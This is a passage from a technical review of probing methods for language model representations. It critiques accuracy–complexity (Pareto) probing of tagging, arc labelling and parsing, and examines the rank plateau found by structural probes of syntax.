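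A penalty can miss frontier points when the frontier isn't convex. Suppose probes of rank 1, 2 and 4 reach accuracies of 0.40, 0.45 and 0.85, and a researcher picks the probe with the highest accuracy minus $\mu$ times rank. The rank-2 probe beats the rank-1 probe only if $\mu$ is below 0.05, and beats the rank-4 probe only if $\mu$ is above 0.20. So no value of $\mu$ selects the rank-2 probe, even though no other probe dominates it. A rank cap of 2 would find it. Weight decay on an MLP isn't guaranteed to trace the frontier either, because the loss isn't convex.

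Even in the convex case, the probes can be unevenly spaced in nuclear norm. Pimentel and colleagues spread $\lambda$ evenly on a logarithmic scale from $2^{-10}$ (about 0.001) to 8, and added probes with $\lambda = 0$. But *Approximate Regularization Paths for Nuclear Norm Minimization Using Singular Value Bounds* (2015) notes that how the solution depends on $\lambda$ is difficult to predict. An even grid may therefore produce many probes with similar norms and leave wide gaps elsewhere, and the gaps may fall in different places for different representations. Under a step function, each gap reduces the representation's measured area. The researcher should add values of $\lambda$ where the recorded norms are far apart.

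Fest and colleagues study a way to approximate the whole curve with about as much computation as one fit. The optimiser starts from the solution for a large $\lambda$ and lowers $\lambda$ slightly at every step, so the weights along the way should approximate the solutions for the intermediate values. The researchers prove convergence only at the final $\lambda$, so it would be prudent to check some intermediate points. *Low-rank optimization with trace norm penalty* (2011) uses a suitable check, the duality gap, which is a computable upper limit on how far the objective is above its minimum.

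All of this concerns training loss, while the published curves show accuracy. Suppose a sweep gives these results:

| λ | Nuclear norm | Training loss per word | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 60 | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| 0.1 | 150 | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| 0 | 380 | 0.15 | 0.89 |

All four probes can be on the frontier of training loss against norm, but the third dominates the fourth on held-out accuracy because the fourth has overfitted. A probe whose training the researcher stopped early may be off the training frontier and still have the best held-out accuracy for its norm. A $\lambda$ sweep may therefore not find the frontier of held-out accuracy, and the researcher has to measure that accuracy before removing dominated probes.

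### The best of many noisy runs

A probe's measured accuracy depends partly on chance. On a test set of 1,600 words, a probe with a true accuracy of 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.01. If ten such probes have independent errors, the best of them will score about 0.815 on average, and the best of 50 will score about 0.822. Probes tested on the same words tend to make similar mistakes, which reduces this overestimate but doesn't remove it.

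A frontier records the best score reached at or below each complexity, so noise also affects its shape. Suppose twelve probes of increasing rank are equally accurate. If their measured scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.01, the frontier still climbs by about 0.016 on average from the first rank to the last. A flat curve can therefore look like a gradual trade-off between accuracy and complexity. The bias also favours representations with more training runs or more variable ones.

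Feurer, Eggensperger and colleagues (2022) describe the same problem in hyperparameter tuning in *Mind the Gap*. They tuned a random forest and a linear classifier for precision and recall on a credit dataset of 1,000 examples. They chose the frontier on validation data, then computed its hypervolume on test data in two ways. The optimistic version leaves out any chosen model that another chosen model dominates on the test data. The pessimistic version leaves out the models that dominate others, because a user can't know in advance which models will do well.

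Increasing the search from 200 to 500 random settings raised the forest's validation hypervolume from 0.643 to 0.656. The optimistic test value also rose, from 0.627 to 0.638, but the pessimistic one fell from 0.606 to 0.572. For the linear classifier, both test values fell. Feurer and colleagues used a single split of a small dataset, which they chose because it would give variable results, so the effect is probably smaller on a large treebank, though it could be just as large on one with a few hundred test words.

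They also explain why choosing the frontier on the test set doesn't solve the problem. It discards models that a user might have picked, which overstates the area under the frontier, and it rewards submitting as many models as possible.

The remedy is simpler for probes, because a probe's complexity is the same on development and test data and only its accuracy changes. At each complexity limit, the researcher picks the probe with the best development accuracy and reports that probe's test accuracy. The resulting curve may dip in places, and removing the dips would bring the bias back.

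Repeating each setting with several random seeds shows how much of a difference comes from randomness in training. One can average the results across seeds at each setting before removing dominated probes, or draw a frontier for each seed and report the spread. Pooling all the seeds and keeping the best results would again select for luck. To measure the uncertainty from the test set, one can resample its sentences with replacement many times, recompute both areas each time, and report an interval for their difference.

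If each accuracy in the comparison of A and B has an independent standard error of 0.01, the difference between the two areas has a standard error of about 0.008, whether the areas are computed up to rank 8 or rank 16. A's lead of 0.0125 up to rank 8 is then about one and a half standard errors, which could easily be chance, while B's lead of 0.034 up to rank 16 is about four. Pimentel and colleagues published their areas to two decimal places without intervals, so a difference of 0.01 between two representations is weak evidence that either is better.

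## What the curves showed for tagging, arc labelling and parsing

In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel and colleagues drew accuracy–complexity curves for Basque, English, Finnish, Marathi and Turkish, using the Universal Dependencies 2.5 treebanks. They compared BERT, fastText, one-hot and random vectors in every language. For English they added ALBERT and RoBERTa, two later relatives of BERT trained only on English text. Their BERT was multilingual, which put it at some disadvantage in English. BERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa all split words into pieces, so the researchers averaged the pieces' output vectors to get one vector per word.

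The tagging and arc-labelling experiments included three sweeps for each representation in each language: 50 linear probes with a nuclear-norm penalty, 50 linear probes with a rank cap, and 50 MLPs compared by label-shuffled complexity. The MLPs had up to five hidden layers and dropout of up to 0.5. The first hidden layer had 32 to 1,024 units, and each further layer was half as wide as the one before it.

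### The measures disagree

These are the areas under the tagging frontiers for Finnish and English, with the nuclear norm cut off at 400:

| Representation | Finnish, norm | Finnish, rank | Finnish, label-shuffled | English, norm | English, rank | English, label-shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| fastText | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
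| One-hot | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Random | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| ALBERT | – | – | – | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| RoBERTa | – | – | – | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.78 |

In Finnish, fastText beats BERT by 0.04 when complexity is measured by nuclear norm, loses by 0.02 under rank, and ties under label-shuffled complexity. In English, BERT beats RoBERTa by 0.04 under nuclear norm and loses by 0.01 under rank. These results are examples of the problem Belinkov described, that the order of two representations can flip under a different measure.

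Some results hold on all three measures. In English, ALBERT has the largest area for both tagging and arc labelling (0.89, 0.87 and 0.81 for arc labelling), and BERT has a larger area than fastText for both tasks.

The scores aren't comparable across columns, though. A rank sweep has no probes between rank 0 and rank 1, so with 17 tags and a step-shaped frontier, even a perfect representation scores only about 0.94. BERT's drop from 0.91 to 0.80 in English therefore partly reflects where the scale begins.

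Pimentel and colleagues recognise that the choice of complexity measure affects the findings. They recommend that anyone who introduces a measure state whether it describes a family of models or a single trained model, and whether it concerns what the model can represent or what training tends to produce. A rank cap and a nuclear-norm penalty differ on the second point, so there is no reason to expect both to rank BERT and fastText alike.

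### Is scale the reason?

Rescaling a representation changes the norm a probe needs but not its rank, so vector scale may explain why the norm and rank results differ. The best evidence for this comes from English arc labelling. RoBERTa's area is 0.79 by norm, against 0.87 for BERT, but the two models tie on the measures that don't depend on scale, at 0.85 by rank and 0.80 by label-shuffled complexity.

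That suggests scale is the cause but doesn't establish it, and one piece of code is evidence against it. The Probe-Ably toolkit's Python package, probe_ably, contains a linear probe that its developers adapted from the code for *Pareto Probing*. This probe divides every vector by its length before applying the weights. If the original experiments did the same, every vector had length one, and differences in overall length can't explain the results.

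Dividing by length would still leave differences in shape. Suppose one model's vectors point in roughly the same direction, so that two typical words have a cosine similarity of 0.9. After the division, their vectors are 0.45 apart, while two perpendicular vectors are 1.41 apart. A probe then needs weights about three times as large to produce the same difference in scores. Large values in a few coordinates could have a similar effect, because they would dominate the length and leave the other coordinates small. One could test this by standardising each coordinate, repeating the norm sweep and checking whether RoBERTa catches up.

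The cutoff at 400 is another possible explanation. The uncapped plots in *Pareto Probing* extend to at least 1,000 for Finnish tagging and 5,000 for English arc labelling, so the published areas exclude most of the range. The rank sweep had no such cutoff. If BERT's Finnish probes were two percentage points more accurate than fastText's at every norm above 400, raising the cutoff to 1,200 would eliminate BERT's deficit of 0.04 over the first 400 units.

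The probe_ably code also averages the cross-entropy over the training words, whereas the published objective sums it. The published values of $\lambda$ make more sense with an average. With a summed loss on a treebank of 200,000 words, even the largest value, $\lambda = 8$, amounts to only 0.00004 per word, which is probably too weak to produce very simple probes. With an averaged loss and vectors of length one, the same value is strong enough to make the all-zero matrix the best solution. If the experiments used the average, a given $\lambda$ had about the same effect on small and large treebanks.

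One plausible reason fastText does so well in Finnish is that it builds a word's vector partly from its character sequences. Finnish, Basque and Turkish words carry a lot of grammar in their endings, and these are the three languages in which fastText beats BERT at tagging when complexity is measured by nuclear norm. Character sequences also give fastText a sensible vector for words the probe never saw in training.

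### Do one-hot vectors win when probes are simple?

Pimentel and colleagues report that fastText and one-hot vectors "Pareto-dominate" BERT on tagging in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, with higher accuracy at every nuclear norm. The table lists the areas under their nuclear-norm curves, which help in interpreting this claim. The last row gives the accuracy of their most-common-tag dictionary.

| Tagging | Basque | English | Finnish | Marathi | Turkish |
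|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| fastText | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| One-hot | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Random | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Dictionary accuracy | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.83 |

One-hot vectors do not dominate BERT on their own, because their area is smaller than BERT's in all five languages. They can therefore be ahead for only part of the range, presumably at the lowest norms, and fastText must account for the rest of the lead. In English, the pooled frontier consists of one-hot vectors for simple probes and ALBERT for complex ones.

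The claim is even weaker when complexity is measured by rank. Pimentel and colleagues describe the rank results as showing a similar trend, but BERT has a larger area than fastText in both Basque (0.78 to 0.76) and Finnish, so fastText doesn't dominate BERT on its own in either language. It could do so only in Turkish, where fastText has the larger area (0.76 to 0.75).

The norm limit seems to have barely restricted the one-hot probes. A one-hot probe's only input is the word's identity, so it can hardly do better than giving each word its most common tag, as the dictionary does. In English, its area is 0.85 and the dictionary's accuracy is 0.86. A probe with zero accuracy below a norm of about 5 and the dictionary's accuracy from there to 400 would have the same area.

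The reason is probably that *Pareto Probing* trained the one-hot vectors along with the probe instead of freezing them. They start out exactly like the random vectors, and this difference alone raises the English area from 0.63 to 0.85.

The published penalty doesn't account for this training. The norm in probe_ably's code likewise covers only the weights and biases of the linear layer, though that code is an adaptation and so is only indirect evidence about the original program.

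The effect of the omission is easy to calculate in an idealised case. If 10,000 word types are divided evenly among 17 tags, and a probe gives each word's correct tag a score of 5 and every other tag 0, the correct tag gets a probability of 0.90.

With true one-hot vectors, $W$ has a column for every word and is itself the dictionary. Each of its 17 rows has about 588 entries equal to 5, so each singular value is $5\sqrt{588} \approx 121$ and the nuclear norm is about 2,060.

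With trained vectors, all the words that share a tag can move to the same point, and the 17 points can be perpendicular unit vectors. $W$ then needs only 17 singular values of 5, so its nuclear norm is 85. The two probes make the same predictions and have memorised the same 10,000 facts, but the norm of the probe with trained vectors is well below the cutoff of 400, while the other's is far above it.

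Training could also lower the norm by enlarging the one-hot vectors, unless the original code divided vectors by their length, as probe_ably does. The reduction in this example doesn't depend on enlarging them, because the trained vectors have length one. A rank cap doesn't reveal the memorising either, because training can arrange the known words so that two directions are enough to tell all the tags apart.

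Label-shuffled complexity is the only one of the three measures that counts the trained vectors, because the probe can also use them to memorise the shuffled labels. On this measure, one-hot vectors tie with random ones for English tagging at 0.70 and trail them by 0.03 to 0.07 in the other four languages, so their advantage disappears. Part of the change must come from the switch to MLPs, which are better than linear probes at recognising fixed random vectors.

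One-hot vectors may well have been the most accurate representation at very low norms, as the paper reports. But the comparison let that representation learn the task and froze the others, so it doesn't show that preferring simple probes requires rating word identity above BERT. Supporting that conclusion would require using true one-hot vectors and counting every column of $W$.

*Pareto Probing* also claims in its introduction that random vectors would "almost always" beat BERT if one wanted simple probes. This would be a more interesting result, because the random vectors did stay frozen. However, their area by norm is at least 0.18 below BERT's in every language on tagging, and at least 0.14 below on arc labelling, so they could lead only in a small part of the range.

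### The argument for harder tasks

Pimentel and colleagues conclude that tagging and arc labelling are "toyish" tasks that hide most of what contextual representations encode. They give three kinds of evidence of unequal quality.

A dictionary gets 86% of English tags right from the word alone, so context could add at most 14 points. The dictionary for arc labelling gives each pair of linked words the most common relation for that pair in the training data. If the pair is new, it uses the most common relation for the dependent, then for the head if the dependent is new too, and finally the most common relation overall. This gets 68% in English and between 58% and 68% across the five languages, so context could make more of a difference in arc labelling than in tagging.

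However, it leaves less room than the 68% suggests. With complexity measured by nuclear norm, one-hot vectors have an area of 0.73 for English arc labelling, and an area can't exceed the best probe's accuracy. At least one probe on word identities therefore beat the dictionary by about five points. For a new pair, the dictionary falls back on a single word, while a probe can combine evidence from both.

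The second piece of evidence is that the MLP curves were flat. Probes with little capacity to memorise were as accurate as much larger ones, and linear probes were almost as accurate as MLPs. When a curve is flat, its area is just the accuracy multiplied by the width of the complexity range, so the sweep adds nothing to what a single probe would show. For example, if every probe is 95% accurate and the simplest has a label-shuffled complexity of 0.2, the area is 0.95 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.76.

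Scrambling the text before measuring how much the probes could memorise made almost no difference on these tasks either. For BERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa, no area changed by more than 0.02 in any language.

The third piece of evidence is that the rankings look wrong, but this reasoning is close to circular. The abstract in the conference's online archive says that the curves often fail to match "widely accepted rankings" of representations, and treats the closer match for dependency parsing as a point in that task's favour. But fastText may in fact make Finnish parts of speech easier to extract, and if researchers keep only the tasks on which BERT beats fastText, their probes can't provide evidence that BERT is better.

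The recommendation to use harder tasks doesn't depend on the circular part of the argument, because the dictionary and the flat curves support it whatever the ranking turns out to be. An easier way to follow it would be to keep tagging but score only words such as "blind", which have more than one tag in the training data. A probe on one-hot or fastText vectors would have to give every occurrence of such a word the same tag, so any advantage of context would be easy to see.

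### Dependency parsing

In the parsing probe, one MLP gives word $i$ a vector $a_i$ as a possible head, and another gives word $j$ a vector $b_j$ as a dependent. The probability that $i$ is the head of $j$ is

$$p(i \to j) = \frac{\exp(a_i^\top W b_j)}{\sum_{i'} \exp(a_{i'}^\top W b_j)}$$

Pimentel and colleagues took the most probable head for each word separately, so the predicted links need not form a tree. They scored the probe by the share of words that received the right head (the unlabelled attachment score, or UAS). These are the areas under its curves, with label-shuffled complexity on the other axis:

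| Language | BERT | fastText | One-hot | Random | ALBERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Finnish | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.28 | – | – |
| Basque | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.32 | – | – |
| Turkish | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.30 | – | – |
| Marathi | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.24 | – | – |

The curves now rise with complexity instead of lying flat. Linear probes did clearly worse than MLPs, which also suggests that the task is harder. The gap between BERT and fastText is wider as well. This is BERT's area minus fastText's on the same complexity measure:

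| Task | Basque | English | Finnish | Marathi | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.00 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Arc labelling | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Parsing | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.13 | −0.02 | 0.04 |

BERT's lead grows a great deal from tagging to parsing in Basque, English and Finnish. In Turkish, most of the change comes between tagging and arc labelling. The complexity measure probably puts BERT at a disadvantage, because contextual vectors make shuffled labels easier to memorise. Its lead in these four languages is therefore more likely underestimated than overestimated.

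Pimentel and colleagues infer that contextual representations encode much more syntax than non-contextual ones. But part of the gap could arise because the parsing probe gets word order only through the vectors. In "the dog chased the cat", fastText gives both occurrences of "the" the same vector, so the probe must give them the same head and can be right about only one of them. BERT's vectors carry information about position, so a probe can learn that an article usually attaches to a noun just after it, which takes some knowledge of where words are but not much knowledge of syntax.

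The English results fit this explanation. The area is 0.40 for fastText and 0.39 for random vectors, so fastText's training on large amounts of text added 0.01 for a parser with no access to word order. In Finnish, where case endings mark many grammatical relations, fastText's area is 0.10 higher than that of random vectors.

The experiment lacks a baseline that captures word order but no other context. An untrained BERT could serve as one, like the untrained recurrent network that Hewitt and Liang used. Another option is to append each word's position to its fastText vector. Until someone subtracts such a baseline, the 0.17 in English is best read as the value of all context, including word position.

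The results for the simplest parsers change when complexity is measured by nuclear norm. With a cutoff of 700, one-hot vectors did best under tight limits, as they did in tagging. The same objection applies, because only the one-hot vectors were trained for parsing.

### The Marathi exception

Marathi is the only language in which fastText beats BERT at parsing, by 0.27 to 0.25. Pimentel and colleagues don't discuss this exception, but the tagging results suggest that the complexity measure may be responsible. BERT beats fastText at Marathi tagging when complexity is measured by norm (0.80 to 0.78) or rank (0.74 to 0.70). With label-shuffled complexity, BERT scores 0.50, below both fastText (0.57) and even random vectors (0.52).

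The Marathi treebank is by far the smallest of the five, with a few hundred sentences. A probe on BERT's vectors can memorise a large share of so few shuffled labels, so even a small probe counts as complex and BERT's whole curve shifts to the right. This would lower the area under it without any loss of accuracy.

Chance could also account for a gap of 0.02, because a score of 0.40 on a test set of 400 words has a standard error of about 0.024. A multilingual model may also represent Marathi poorly. Comparing the best accuracies of the two sets of parsers would help separate these explanations, because a shift along the complexity axis would not change them.

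### A later application

Jullien and colleagues adopted the method in their ontology study, running sweeps on 2,760 sentences, with 460 in each of six categories. Their tables report only the most selective probe from each sweep, with its accuracy, and the curves are in the supplementary material.

Choosing one probe in this way can hide a disagreement that a curve would reveal. For a version of BERT fine-tuned on MNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, the chosen MLP probe had an accuracy of 0.55 and a selectivity of 0.18. For a version fine-tuned on MRPC, a paraphrase dataset, the chosen probe had an accuracy of 0.42 and a selectivity of 0.25. The MNLI version looks better by accuracy and the MRPC version by selectivity, but the two probes may also differ in complexity.

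The selectivity figures are also puzzling. An accuracy of 0.55 and a selectivity of 0.18 imply that the MNLI probe got 37% of the control labels right. With six categories and a random label for each sentence, no probe should get much more than 17% on sentences it hasn't seen. Either the control labels weren't independent or the control score included training examples, and in both cases the selectivities don't measure quite what they appear to.

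Jullien and colleagues also fine-tuned the whole networks on the same six categories, which raised accuracy to between 0.86 and 0.90, compared with 0.57 for the best probe on frozen vectors. Fine-tuning can be thought of as the far end of the complexity axis, where the "probe" includes the entire network. The gap of about 30 points shows how much accuracy can lie beyond the range of a sweep over small probes, although fine-tuned accuracy is better evidence of what the network can learn than of what its frozen vectors contain.

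## Structural probes and the number of dimensions that encode syntax

A linear probe for 17 tags never needs more than 16 directions, so its rank can reveal little about how much of a network's vector space a property takes up. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, introduced a probe whose rank is not limited in this way. They tested whether a network's vectors contain whole dependency trees, and found that accuracy stopped improving once the probe could use 64 or 128 directions. They suggested that the probe finds the part of the space a network uses to encode syntax, in which case this number would measure how many dimensions syntax needs.

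### From vectors to a tree

The distance between two words in a dependency tree is the number of links on the path between them. In the usual analysis of "love is blind", "blind" is the head of both other words, so it is one link from each, and "love" and "is" are two links apart.

A structural probe is a matrix $B$ with $k$ rows and $d$ columns, which turns each word's vector into $k$ numbers. The predicted distance between two words is the squared length of the difference between their transformed vectors:

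$$d_B(h_i, h_j)^2 = \|B(h_i - h_j)\|^2$$

Training chooses the $B$ that brings these predictions closest to the true distances $d_T$, over all pairs of words in each sentence $s$:

$$\min_B \sum_{s} \frac{1}{|s|^2} \sum_{i,j} \left| d_T(w_i, w_j) - d_B(h_i, h_j)^2 \right|$$

A sentence of $|s|$ words has $|s|^2$ pairs, so the division stops long sentences from dominating. All sentences share the same $B$.

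To parse a new sentence, the researcher computes the predicted distance between every pair of words and takes the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. The undirected unlabelled attachment score (UUAS) is the share of true links that appear in this tree, ignoring punctuation.

Suppose $B$ maps "love" to (0, 0), "blind" to (1, 0) and "is" to (1, 1). The squared distances are 1 from "love" to "blind", 1 from "blind" to "is", and 2 from "love" to "is", as in the tree. The minimum spanning tree consists of the two shorter links.

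This tree doesn't show which word of each linked pair is the head. To identify the head, Hewitt and Manning trained a second matrix $B$ so that the squared length $\|Bh\|^2$ matches a word's depth, the number of links between it and the root of the sentence. The shallower of two linked words is the head. Depth could need only one dimension, while distances need many more. A single row of $B$ would be enough for depth if some direction in the vectors encoded its square root.

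### Accuracy on the Penn Treebank

| Representation | UUAS (%) | Correct root (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Each word linked to the next | 48.9 | 2.9 |
| ELMo's context-free word vectors | 26.8 | 54.3 |
| Weighted average of those vectors | 51.7 | 54.3 |
| Those vectors after a random BiLSTM | 59.8 | 64.4 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 86.5 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 88.0 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 89.4 |
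| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7 | 90.1 |

The first row uses no vectors and shows that almost half the links in English newspaper text join neighbouring words. The weighted average gives each word a mixture of all the vectors in its sentence, with weights that halve for every word of distance. The BiLSTM is a recurrent network that processes the sentence in both directions, and here its weights are random.

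The random network is the most useful baseline because it has the same capacity as ELMo's first layer but no training. ELMo scores 17.2 points higher, and this difference is a better estimate of what ELMo learned about syntax than its score of 77.0. Hewitt and Manning found that the random network's trees were mostly simple departures from a chain of neighbouring words.

### The rank sweep

The probes in the table had square matrices, so nothing limited their rank. Hewitt and Manning then trained separate probes with fewer rows, $k$. For ELMo, BERT-base and BERT-large, increasing $k$ beyond 64 or 128 did not improve UUAS further. Sixty-four is about 8% of BERT-base's 768 dimensions and 6% of the 1,024 in ELMo and BERT-large. Hewitt and Manning called the required rank surprisingly low and noted "with curiosity" that it seemed to be about the same for all three models.

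A low-rank structural probe can have more weights than a linear probe with no rank constraint. With 64 rows and vectors of length 1,024, $B$ has 65,536 weights, while the full matrix of a 17-tag linear probe on the same vectors has 17,408.

Penalising the nuclear norm is another way to limit the probe. The squared distance depends on $B$ only through the matrix $A = B^\top B$, and the nuclear norm of $A$ equals the sum of the squared entries of $B$. Ordinary weight decay on a structural probe is therefore a nuclear-norm penalty on $A$. White, Pimentel and colleagues used this penalty as one of two regularisers in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe* (2021). Varying the penalty's strength would give an accuracy–complexity curve without fixing $k$ in advance, although the norm would again depend on the scale of the vectors.

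### How many dimensions a tree needs

In the example with "love", "blind" and "is", the two links are perpendicular. This is unavoidable. Let $u$ and $v$ be the steps along two consecutive links, each of length one. The words at the two ends are two links apart, so

$$\|u + v\|^2 = 1 + 1 + 2\,u \cdot v = 2$$

and therefore $u \cdot v = 0$. Adding a third step $w$ to the path gives a squared length of $3 + 2\,u \cdot w$, since the consecutive steps are already perpendicular. The true distance is 3, so $u$ and $w$ must be perpendicular too. The same argument extends to longer paths, and any two links in a tree lie on some path. Every link therefore needs a direction of its own, and an exact copy of an $n$-word tree needs $n - 1$ dimensions.

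That many dimensions are also enough, because one can start at any word and step in a new perpendicular direction for each link. *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* (Reif, Yuan and colleagues, 2019) proved this and offered it as an explanation of why squared distance suits trees.

Ordinary Euclidean distance can't exactly match the distances between words in many parse trees. If a head has three dependents, each dependent is one link from the head and two links from the others, so the head must lie exactly halfway between every pair of dependents. That would put all three dependents at the same point, however many dimensions there are, even though they should be two units apart. Hewitt and Manning found that squared distance consistently worked better and left the reason for future work, but this geometric constraint is probably a large part of the explanation.

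### Could the plateau reflect sentence length?

The training portion of the Penn Treebank has about 20 links per sentence, not counting punctuation, and sentences of more than 50 words are rare. Sixty-four dimensions are enough to represent any tree of up to 65 words exactly, so adding more would improve the fit very little, whichever network supplied the vectors. This might explain why probe accuracy levelled off at about the same rank for three networks of different widths and designs, in which case the plateau is partly due to the length of English newspaper sentences.

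This is an inference from the geometry, not an experimental finding. Sentence length may not be the whole explanation, for two reasons. First, UUAS doesn't require exact distances. A chain of 50 words fits on a line, where the minimum spanning tree joins each word to its neighbour. A head with five dependents fits in a plane, with the head at the centre of a regular pentagon and the dependents at the corners, because the corners are further from each other than from the centre. Recovering every link can therefore take far fewer than $n - 1$ dimensions.

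Second, the dimensions of an exact copy aren't equally important. The top five directions account for 90% of the points' total variance for a chain of 21 words, but only 26% for one head with 20 dependents. Real trees fall between these, so accuracy could flatten well before the probe has a dimension for every link.

Sentence length limits how many dimensions one tree needs, but the same $B$ has to work for every sentence. A network that used different directions for different sentences could have required hundreds of rows. The plateau therefore suggests that ELMo and BERT reuse the same modest set of directions across sentences. The remaining directions could still contain syntax, such as a second copy of the same information that the probe wouldn't need.

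One could repeat the sweep separately on short and long sentences to test the role of length. If length determines where the curve flattens, probes for ten-word sentences should level off by about nine dimensions. Another test would be to embed the treebank's trees exactly in artificial vectors, add noise, and see where the curve flattens without a language model. Hewitt and Manning did not split their sweep by length, and later studies have mostly used $k = 64$ by default.

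### What the training objective rewards

*A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (Hall Maudslay, Valvoda et al., 2020) compared the structural probe with a more conventional dependency parser that had the same small set of parameters. The parser scored higher on UUAS in seven of nine languages, by 11.1 points in English. The structural probe did better on the other common measure, the rank correlation between predicted and true distances.

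Hewitt and Manning anticipated part of this objection. They accepted that a more powerful probe would parse better, but said they were testing the stricter hypothesis that the distance between every pair of words matches their distance in the parse tree. That is a fair defence of the probe as a test of geometry. But the parser in the comparison was no larger than the structural probe, so the probe's UUAS underestimates how many links a simple model can recover from BERT.

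White and colleagues made the structural probe non-linear without adding parameters. Their most successful version used a radial-basis function (RBF) kernel, which replaces the squared distance with

$$2 - 2\exp\left(-\frac{\|B(h_i - h_j)\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

This corresponds to measuring ordinary squared distance in a space with infinitely many dimensions. On multilingual BERT, the kernel raised UUAS in all six languages they tested, for example from 57.96 to 62.77 in English and from 48.52 to 56.96 in Tamil. They concluded that BERT encodes at least some syntactic information non-linearly.

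The conclusion doesn't follow, because a linear probe with the same $B$ would predict the same trees and get the same UUAS. The kernel distance always rises when $\|B(h_i - h_j)\|^2$ rises, so the two distances put all pairs of words in the same order, and the minimum spanning tree depends only on this order. The kernel helped only by leading training to a better $B$.

The likely reason is that the squared kernel distance never exceeds 2. It can't match a tree distance of 5 or 10, so training concentrates on separating linked words from all the others. White and colleagues point out that this may explain why the kernel improved UUAS more than the rank correlation, which fell in English, Finnish and Korean.

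The parser and kernel results both suggest that a probe trained to fit every distance recovers fewer links than it could. A probe trained only to find links doesn't have to give each link a perpendicular direction, so its accuracy might level off well below 64 dimensions on the same vectors. Until someone runs the rank sweep with such a probe, 64 should be understood as the number of dimensions that suffice for fitting distances.

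### Variants that count dimensions differently

*A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2024) added the type and direction of each link to the geometry. Its polar probe is a single matrix trained to make distances match the tree, as in the structural probe, and to make links of the same type point in the same direction, perpendicular to links of other types. The direction between two linked words then shows which relation they have and which one is the head.

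These goals conflict. In "the cat chases the mouse", the same relation links each article to its noun. The two links must be perpendicular for the distances to be exact, but parallel to meet the second goal. If they are parallel and the other links are perpendicular, the squared distance between the two articles is 2, although they are four links apart in the tree. The minimum spanning tree is still correct, which may be why the polar probe matched the structural probe's UUAS despite its extra task.

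A geometry that reuses directions in this way needs one dimension per relation type, regardless of sentence length. The Penn Treebank annotation has about 42 types, so a plateau near 64 would also be unsurprising on this account. But the account must be incomplete, because two adjectives attached to the same noun would have the same position, and the spanning tree would wrongly link them.

Diego-Simón and colleagues ran the clearest later sweep over dimension. On Llama-2-7B, whose vectors have 4,096 coordinates, UUAS, the accuracy of relation types, and the share of links with the correct head and type all peaked at around 128 dimensions. Their sentences came from the English Web Treebank and averaged about 15 words, fewer than in the Penn Treebank. If length alone determined the plateau, it should have come before 128 dimensions. But this isn't a clean test, because the polar probe also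 has to separate relation types, and the network and annotation were different. They also plotted performance against sentence length for different models, but not for different values of $k$.

As with any rank cap, a decline in accuracy at settings above the peak must come from overfitting or the optimiser, not from the extra directions making the tree harder to represent.

The number of dimensions needed also depends on the geometry of the space. *Probing BERT in Hyperbolic Spaces* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2021) mapped BERT's vectors into hyperbolic space, where volume grows exponentially with distance from the centre, as the number of words in a branching tree can grow with depth. Two hyperbolic dimensions can represent the distances in any finite tree as accurately as one likes, up to an overall scale, whereas representing a tree of $n$ words exactly with squared Euclidean distance takes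 $n - 1$ dimensions. A claim about how many dimensions syntax occupies is therefore incomplete without the probe's distance measure.

Limisiewicz and Mareček (2021), in *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes*, split the probe matrix $B$ into a rotation followed by a separate scaling of each coordinate. A full-size probe in this form can still represent the same distances, because the singular value decomposition writes any square matrix as a rotation, a scaling and a second rotation, and the second rotation doesn't change distances. The absolute values of the scaling factors are the singular values of $B$, so a researcher can train one probe and count the singular values above a cutoff instead of training a new probe for each $k$. This count depends on the cutoff and may exceed the rank of the smallest probe that would do equally well.

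### Word identity and nonsense words

Pimentel and colleagues objected that Hewitt and Manning did not include a one-hot baseline. ELMo's context-free vectors partly serve this purpose, but they were frozen. As in the tagging experiments, a learned vector for each word could adapt to the task and do better.

A one-hot baseline would face a hard limit, because repeated words in a sentence would be at distance zero and the spanning tree would link them. It is therefore unlikely to match BERT's 82.5%, but it would be more useful in the rank sweep. If one-hot vectors also levelled off near 64 dimensions, the plateau would not be a property of trained networks.

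Hewitt and Liang's control tasks are of little help here. White and colleagues did not use them because the tasks assign labels to word types, while a syntax tree belongs to a whole sentence. Even the control for dependency edges doesn't generally produce a tree, so a structural probe would have no distances to fit. The random network is therefore the main check on whether a probe learns the task by itself.

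A probe might also use meaning as a shortcut. In "the dog chased the cat", it could link "dog" and "chased" because dogs often chase things, without any information about the sentence's grammar. In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) trained probes on normal sentences, then tested them on sentences of invented words that kept English grammatical structure, as in Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky". Scores fell for BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, but in most cases stayed above the baselines.

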